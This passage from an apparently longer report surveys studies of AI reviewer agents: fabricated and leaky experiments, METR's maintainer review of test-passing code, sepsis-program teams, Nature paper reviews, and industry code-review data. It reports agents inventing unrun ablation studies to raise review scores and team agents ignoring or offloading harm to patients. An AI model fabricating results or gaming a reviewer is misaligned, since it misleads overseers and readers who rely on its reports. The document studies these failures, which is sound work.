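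Lean also does not check whether a result is new. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems in January, and Harmonic's Aristotle system formalized them. One problem turned out to be a question from a 2012 test for selecting China's olympiad team.

### Experiments that nobody ran

A reviewer who sees only an experimental paper can't tell whether the work it describes was done, whereas a mathematical paper contains the proof itself. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, 2025) encountered this problem while building a system that takes a published machine-learning paper and its code, tries to improve the method, and writes a new paper. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the experiments and the text, and GPT-4o reviewed the drafts.

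The reviewer sometimes complained that a draft had too few ablation studies, which are experiments that remove one part of a method to see whether it matters. The complaint was reasonable, but the writing agent was only revising the text at that stage and could not run new experiments. It often responded by adding ablation studies that nobody had run, and the review score went up. The reviewer had no way to notice, because an invented result looks like a real one in a manuscript.

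Telling the writing agent not to invent results reduced the problem but did not solve it. Giving it a clear, detailed summary of the completed experiments was particularly important. A designer could also send requests for new experiments back to the agent that runs them, and let the writing agent say that an experiment was not done.

Even with these measures, the researchers found that two of the three papers they checked against the code and results described experiments that never took place. The made-up experiments were in secondary analyses, where readers are less likely to look closely. The researchers judged these three papers the best of 18, so the others may well have been worse.

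DeepReviewer, a model trained to review papers, gave the three papers an average of 5.75 out of 10. Papers from five other AI systems averaged between 2.75 and 4.5. For one of the three topics, the system had also written versions that scored higher than the selected paper but contained more invented numbers and claims. A high review score therefore did not indicate that a paper described its experiments truthfully.

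A reviewer who could see the code and results would notice if an experiment had never been run. Luo and colleagues found that this access also helps reviewers notice several other faults. But some errors are hard to recognize even in the code. In one project, the task was to distinguish images of familiar kinds of objects from images of unfamiliar kinds. The test program processed the images in batches, each containing only one of the two groups. The agent's code adjusted each image's score using statistics from its whole batch, so the score partly reflected which group the batch came from.

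To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose three familiar images score 4, 5 and 6 for unfamiliarity, and three unfamiliar ones score 5, 6 and 7. The AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one, is 0.78. If the code treats each group as a batch and adds the batch's average to its scores, the familiar images score 9, 10 and 11 and the unfamiliar ones 11, 12 and 13. The AUROC rises to 0.94, although nothing new has been measured about any single image. The gain would disappear in real use, where nobody would sort the images into groups beforehand.

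The system stopped looking for improvements once the code ran without errors and beat the original method, so it could count an error like this as a success. Miyai and colleagues say human experts recognize the mistake immediately, but the agent made it often, and better coding agents probably won't end the problem. A reviewer that knew how the batches were composed could catch the mistake by checking whether an image's score changes when the other images in its batch change.

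### Code that passes its tests

Software teams often rely on automated tests to determine whether a change works. In March 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported a study in which four maintainers of three open-source Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes to those projects without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The changes were attempts at 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The models that wrote them ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

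The maintainers would have merged only a third to a half as many changes as passed the tests. But maintainers are strict, and they don't always agree. When METR gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model whose changes maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, about half of the AI changes that passed the tests would still not be merged.

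The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes that had passed:

- The change did not properly fix the problem, or had bugs of its own.
- It fixed the problem but broke other code.
- It worked, but the code was too long or did not follow the project's standards.

Only the first two reasons clearly indicate false approvals. Tests normally don't measure readability, so a change with clumsy code can pass them even when they work as intended. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but also had more changes that failed to solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

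Fussiness about style probably doesn't explain the whole gap. METR also asked how close each change was to being ready to merge. Even when it counted every change that was more than 80% ready as passing, the models scored roughly half as high as they did on the tests. About 85% of the human-written changes met a similar standard.

Test failures were much more reliable than passes. Maintainers reviewed rejected changes for 27 tasks and found only one task where a valid solution had failed the tests. A team could therefore reasonably use tests to reject changes automatically, but not to approve them without further review.

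METR doesn't conclude that the models can't write acceptable code. They had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after review. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally use, though METR told them the changes had passed tests.

### Taking the author's word

A reviewer can have access to the right evidence and still not look at it. This happened in the false-consensus case described earlier, where a critic dropped a correct objection after a reply that cited no code. A model that is lenient toward its own work can also fail to look at the evidence.

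A reviewer can easily take a citation on trust, because checking it properly means opening another paper. Training Aletheia to search the web mostly stopped it from inventing papers, but it still sometimes cited real papers for results they don't contain. For example, it attributed a "classical result" about prime factors to a real 1976 paper by Galambos that doesn't contain the result. A reviewer that only confirmed the title and author would have approved the citation.

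A rule that makes citations easier to check helps only if the reviewer enforces it. The additional reviewer on FirstProof had instructions to make sure that every citation gave the exact number of the theorem it relied on, but many answers that reached the experts did not do this. Software could have enforced part of the rule by rejecting any citation without a theorem number before the reviewer saw the proof.

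### When nobody checks the whole

Adding reviewers can fail if each is responsible for only one part of the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine at writing a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each team, a manager agent divided the work into eight parts, and the other eight agents wrote one each.

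Under the instructions, the program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. In the test set, 28 of 100 patients had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between meeting the cost limit and catching enough of the sepsis patients, who would die without treatment.

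Teams missed far more sepsis cases than single agents using the same model. The share they caught was 59 percentage points lower with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 points lower with Opus 4.7 and 35 points lower with Opus 4.6. With two weaker models, the gap was five points or less.

The researchers then required a reviewer to approve each part before the team could use it. They tried giving every programmer a separate reviewer, having the programmers review each other, and having the manager review everything. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, and neither did telling the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system and request changes if they had any concern.

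Naming one of the eight programmers as safety lead did help. This agent was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any file. Results were most reliable when the manager also wrote a document at the start describing what a safe system had to do. The table shows the average gain over an ordinary team across the five models, and how much of that gain is linked to three behaviors: testing the whole program, noticing harm to patients, and trying to fix it.

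| Arrangement | More sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share linked to testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 62% |

The gain from the group chat could be due to chance. The document seems to have worked differently from the lead. It didn't make agents test the program more often, but it may have made them more cautious when writing their own parts.

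Srinivasan and colleagues call the underlying problem diffusion of responsibility. In the teams, agents were less likely to run the complete program. When they did see that it would harm patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. Users usually want agents to keep to their assigned tasks, and an agent that changes other agents' work without permission can also cause harm. But no agent in these teams was assigned to check the result.

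Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not work reliably, and neither did telling them to report concerns to the manager. The reviewers may have failed for a similar reason. A reviewer could ask a programmer to change one part, but had no authority to repair a fault caused by how the parts fitted together.

The evidence for this explanation is good but not conclusive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the records and judged whether the agents had tested the program and noticed harm. It had to support each judgment with a quotation, but its input also included the number of patients the program had missed, which could have influenced its judgments. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap between teams and single agents was 3 to 17 points, and the three behaviors consistently explained part of it for only one of the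 five models. The lead and the document together were again the most reliable remedy, although they closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6. All the agents were Claude models, so teams built on other models may behave differently.

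## How do reviewer agents compare with human reviewers?

Human referees often find fewer than 40% of the errors in a paper, so an AI reviewer that finds 40% may still be useful. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which researchers took three published reports of medical trials, removed the authors' names and added nine major errors to each. They asked 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* to take part. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that the reviewers found an average of 2.58 to 3 of the nine errors, or about 29% to 33%. Nearly a quarter of them found one or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*. In another study, cited in *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature*, referees identified a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of trials.

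Human reviewers are also hard to improve. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* covers 22 randomized trials and finds little evidence that training or checklists make reviews better. Adding a reviewer with statistical expertise improved the final papers, but only two trials tested this, both at the same journal. By contrast, in the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, a short list of checks raised Claude's recall by 24 to 32 percentage points.

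The 29% to 33% recall is for a single referee, but journals usually ask two or three. Three referees who each found 30% of the errors would together find 66% if their misses were independent, and probably less in practice.

These figures are risky to compare with the 25% to 81% that AI reviewers found in other papers, because the errors and instructions were different. In the few tests that gave people and models the same work, the models did well. CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than paid contractors, and in DiscoveryAgent's test, four researchers working without AI found one planted error in total.

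### Scientists compare human and AI reviews

Tests with planted errors don't measure the quality of the rest of a review. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 45 scientists to judge complete reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, in physics, biology, medicine and related fields. The scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 separate criticisms.

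The human reviews came from the journals' own peer review. The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, working as agents. They reviewed the version of each paper submitted before peer review, and could open the supplementary files and any submitted code, run programs, and search the web, except for the publisher's pages. Each could make at most five criticisms per paper.

A scientist from the paper's field first decided whether each criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, the scientist rated its importance from 0 to 2. If it had at least some importance, the scientist also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The last column of the table gives the share of criticisms that were correct, rated 2 for importance and supported by enough evidence.

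| Reviewer | Correct | Importance (0–2) | Good on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human, but their correct criticisms were more important on average. All three models lead the best human in the last column, but only GPT-5.2's lead is statistically significant (p = 0.009).

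These percentages measure the quality of a typical criticism, not how much the whole review helped the author. The best human reviewers wrote many more criticisms, partly because they weren't limited to five. Across all the ratings, 544 of their criticisms were good on all three measures, compared with 259 of GPT-5.2's. This may be why the scientists judged GPT-5.2's whole review to be at least as good as the best human's for only 49% of papers, and the other two models' reviews for about 30%.

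Raising the limit on criticisms might close some of this gap. On a benchmark of 78 papers that Kim and colleagues released with the study, GPT-5.4 matched 27% of the best human criticisms when it could make five and 42% when it could make 15. Its precision stayed around 95%, but that figure comes from an AI judge that seems lenient. The same judge put GPT-5.2's precision at 89%, while the scientists put it at 60%.

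The scientists' ratings have weaknesses too. When two scientists rated the importance of the same criticism, they agreed only 60% of the time. The scientists could also tell which reviews came from AI, which may have raised or lowered their ratings. All the papers had eventually been published, so the results don't show how well the models would handle papers that a journal should reject. Some of the published versions may have been in the models' training data, although the agents couldn't look them up.

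### Code that nobody else opened

About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and the scientists judged 82% of these to be correct. Of the 132 comments that praised the AI reviewers, 45 praised their checks of statistics and methods and 28 praised them for reading the submitted code, both of which people tend to skip.

One of the papers used neural networks to calculate how electrons behave in solids. Its main equation multiplied two determinants (numbers calculated from grids of other numbers), one for each direction of electron spin. The paper's algorithm appeared to multiply one determinant by itself, and the code allowed two methods. GPT-5.2 pointed out that readers couldn't tell which method the researchers had used. No other reviewer checked this. The scientist who rated the criticism was impressed, and admitted that they don't regularly read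 code because it takes so long.

The most common complaint about the AI reviewers, made in 54 of 260 negative comments, was that they didn't know what is normal in a field. For example, GPT-5.2 objected that a particle-physics paper gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The objection was accurate, but a scientist who knew the field explained that CERN, the laboratory involved, keeps such details internal and doesn't expect authors to publish them. Another 46 comments were about excessive demands.

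In 37 comments, scientists pointed out that a paper contained something an AI reviewer had called missing. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of future air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, but the paper described the correction and gave its equation. Kim and colleagues suggest that an agent loses such details when it has read more text than fits in its context and has to summarize. If so, this problem should shrink as models handle longer texts. Models may find it harder to learn a field's habits, because researchers don't always write them down.

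Newer models were not clearly better on the 78-paper benchmark. With a limit of five criticisms, Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same F1 as Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored six points lower than GPT-5.2, mainly because it matched fewer of the human criticisms. The results don't include models from late 2026, such as Claude Opus 5.5.

### Can AI reviewers replace a panel?

One AI reviewer raised 27% of the criticisms that a given human had made, and a second human raised 26%. Replacing one member of a panel with an AI would therefore reduce the variety of criticisms only slightly. But AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped with each other much more than humans' did. When Kim and colleagues paired each criticism from one reviewer with each from another, about 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers made the same point, compared with about 3% of the pairs from two humans.

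Together, the three AI reviewers commented on the same part of the paper as 83% of the human criticisms, but made the same point as only 46%. Even among the human criticisms that were good on all three measures, they missed 41%. The AI reviews alone would therefore have directed an author to most of the parts that the humans criticized, but often for a different reason. The limit of five criticisms makes this comparison somewhat unfair to the AI reviewers.

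### Student projects with code

*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) studied a narrower task in more detail, using 72 projects from a graduate statistics course at the University of Michigan. Each project fitted a model of something only partly visible, such as an epidemic known from its reported cases. About five students had reviewed each project, and the instructor had checked their points and combined them into one list.

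Claude Sonnet 4.6 then reviewed the projects in four set-ups. One had no special instructions. The other three had a checklist for this kind of analysis, plus a different addition in each: course notes, the ability to write new instructions for later reviews, or extra steps that checked and challenged the agent's findings. The agents could read and run the code and make up to 15 points per review. They raised 32% to 36% of the points on the human lists, and the differences between set-ups could be due to chance.

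Without special instructions, the agent found many bugs that let a program run but gave wrong results. In one project, an epidemic model counted recoveries instead of new infections. In another, the program tested its model on simulated data instead of the real data. Other code treated a year of stock prices as 365 days, although markets open on only about 252.

The checklist mainly changed what the agents looked for. In one semester, an agent with the checklist and course notes objected in about 13 of 16 projects that the students had not compared their model with a simpler one, an objection the agent without either never raised. The agents with checklists found more faults in the statistical method, while the one without found more in the code and data. Running both kinds would therefore probably be more useful than running one.

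All four agents missed 271 points that the human reviewers had raised:

| What the human reviewers criticized | Points missed by all four agents |
|---|---|
| Argument, such as conclusions that don't follow | 79 |
| Interpretation of the results | 77 |
| Figures, tables and notation | 60 |
| How to improve a model that fits badly | 40 |
| Knowledge of the subject or data | 15 |

Interpretation is difficult when, for example, a student tries many values for the rate at which an infection spreads and the model fits the data almost equally well with all of them. An agent may conclude that the program failed to find the best value. A human reviewer might recognize that the data can't determine the rate, in which case better code won't help.

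About six people produced the human lists, so one agent could hardly have matched them completely. The agents also raised many points that the humans had not. The agent without special instructions raised six or seven major ones per project. Lee and colleagues verified selected examples, but the precision of these extra findings is unknown. AI agents sorted and matched the points. The researchers checked the matches and judged 75% clearly right, 7% wrong and the rest open to dispute.

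Agents sometimes catch faults in writing and argument. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) compares human experts' criticisms of two agent-written papers with the agents' final reviews of their own work. An expert called one paper "dense and heavily hedged", and the agent criticized a 40-line hedged passage in which it had argued with imaginary reviewers.

### Human review in companies that use coding agents

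In companies, AI reviewers mostly work alongside people. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, sponsored the survey. Of the respondents, 47% said their organizations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote. The review could be anything from a follow-up question in the same conversation to a new session with a separate reviewer, which is likely to be less lenient.

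In the same survey, 82% said developers still review most or all AI-written code by hand before accepting it. These reviews may not be very thorough. Some 58% said they understand what the code is for but not every detail, and 11% mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

Human review is also taking longer. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a working paper by Chen and Stratton (2026) of Harvard University, uses records from a company that helps firms track their engineers' work. The August version covers 718 firms and about 300 million events, such as code changes and meetings. Firms adopted coding agents at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in review times at firms that had adopted them with the change over the same period at firms that hadn't. To use invented numbers, if review times rose from 20 hours to 30 at firms with agents and from 20 to 22 at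 firms without them, the researchers would attribute eight of the ten extra hours to the agents. This method assumes that review times would otherwise have changed in the same way at both groups.

After firms adopted agents, pull requests rose by 23%, but the researchers found no clear increase in completed tasks and could rule out one above 12%. Reviews took longer, included more comments and led to more requests for revision. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarizes a November update with data from 655 firms, in which changes took 56% longer to go from submission to approval. Changes waited longer for a reviewer, and the review itself took 58.5% longer.

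The number of bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. Woodruff takes this as a sign that human reviewers are catching the extra faults, and withdraws an earlier claim that most teams now approve AI code without really checking it. That's reasonable, but bug reports don't capture everything that goes wrong. The longer reviews could also mean AI-written code is harder to follow.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also conclude that the human stages of the work limit the gains from AI. A company can still get more changes accepted. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a firm with 802 developers that set out to double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer and had done so by April 2026. That increase alone shows little about how carefully anyone checked the pull requests.

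Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

### Does a clean AI review make people check less?

None of these studies tests this directly. The best test would be to give developers the same faulty changes, tell a random half that an AI reviewer had found nothing wrong, and count how many faults each group caught.

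The closest evidence comes from *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026), which followed 669 developers in 103 code repositories before and after coding agents arrived. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But reviews changed in the same way among 228 developers in repositories without agent activity, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends. These could include AI tools that the control group used without leaving a visible trace.

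Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites industry data in which the number of pull requests accepted without any review rose by 31.3%. The percentage doesn't show how common unreviewed pull requests were before the rise. Osmani attributes the rise to the volume of code rather than misplaced trust in AI, and warns that the companies behind such data sell products for this market.

In the LeadDev survey, 74% of respondents said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. This can catch false alarms but not errors the reviewer missed, because those aren't flagged.

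Over-reliance on a reviewer agent does the most harm with the kinds of error that agents are worst at finding. The following examples use invented rates and assume that the agent and the person find errors independently. If an agent finds 60% of the bugs in some code and a person finds 30%, together they miss 28%. If the person stops checking, the agent alone misses 40%, which is still better than the 70% the person would miss alone. If the agent finds only 10% of the errors of interpretation and the person finds 50%, together they miss 45%. If the person stops checking for these errors, the agent alone misses 90%, compared with the 50% the person would miss alone.

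### Which faults still need a person?

A reviewer agent can do much of the searching for some kinds of fault, but a person should still check for other kinds even when the agent finds none.

| Fault | Who should look first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs, mishandled data, code that contradicts the stated method | An agent with access to the code | Human reviewers often don't read the code |
| A missing standard step | An agent with a checklist for the field | Without one, the agent may not know that the step is expected |
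| Conclusions that don't follow from the results | A person | All four agents missed many of these in the student projects |
| A departure from good practice that may be normal in the field | A specialist | The *Nature* study's AI reviewers often misjudged its importance |
| Code that doesn't fit the project | Someone who maintains it | METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed tests |

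Someone has to check the reviewer agents' objections, even for the first two rows. Between 14% and 18% of the AI criticisms in the *Nature* study were incorrect or unclear, and OpenAI developers changed their code in response to only about half of the comments from the company's reviewer agent.

The need for a person to look for what the agent missed depends on how serious a mistake would be. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's head, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes go live without human review. Gill would send changes to payments, access rules or database structure to an engineer responsible for that area. CodeRabbit also counts the defects each engineer introduces, and requires human review for anyone who has released risky changes without asking for it. Few other companies could check whether such a policy was safe, since only 22% of the survey's respondents said their organizations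 track defects that reach users.
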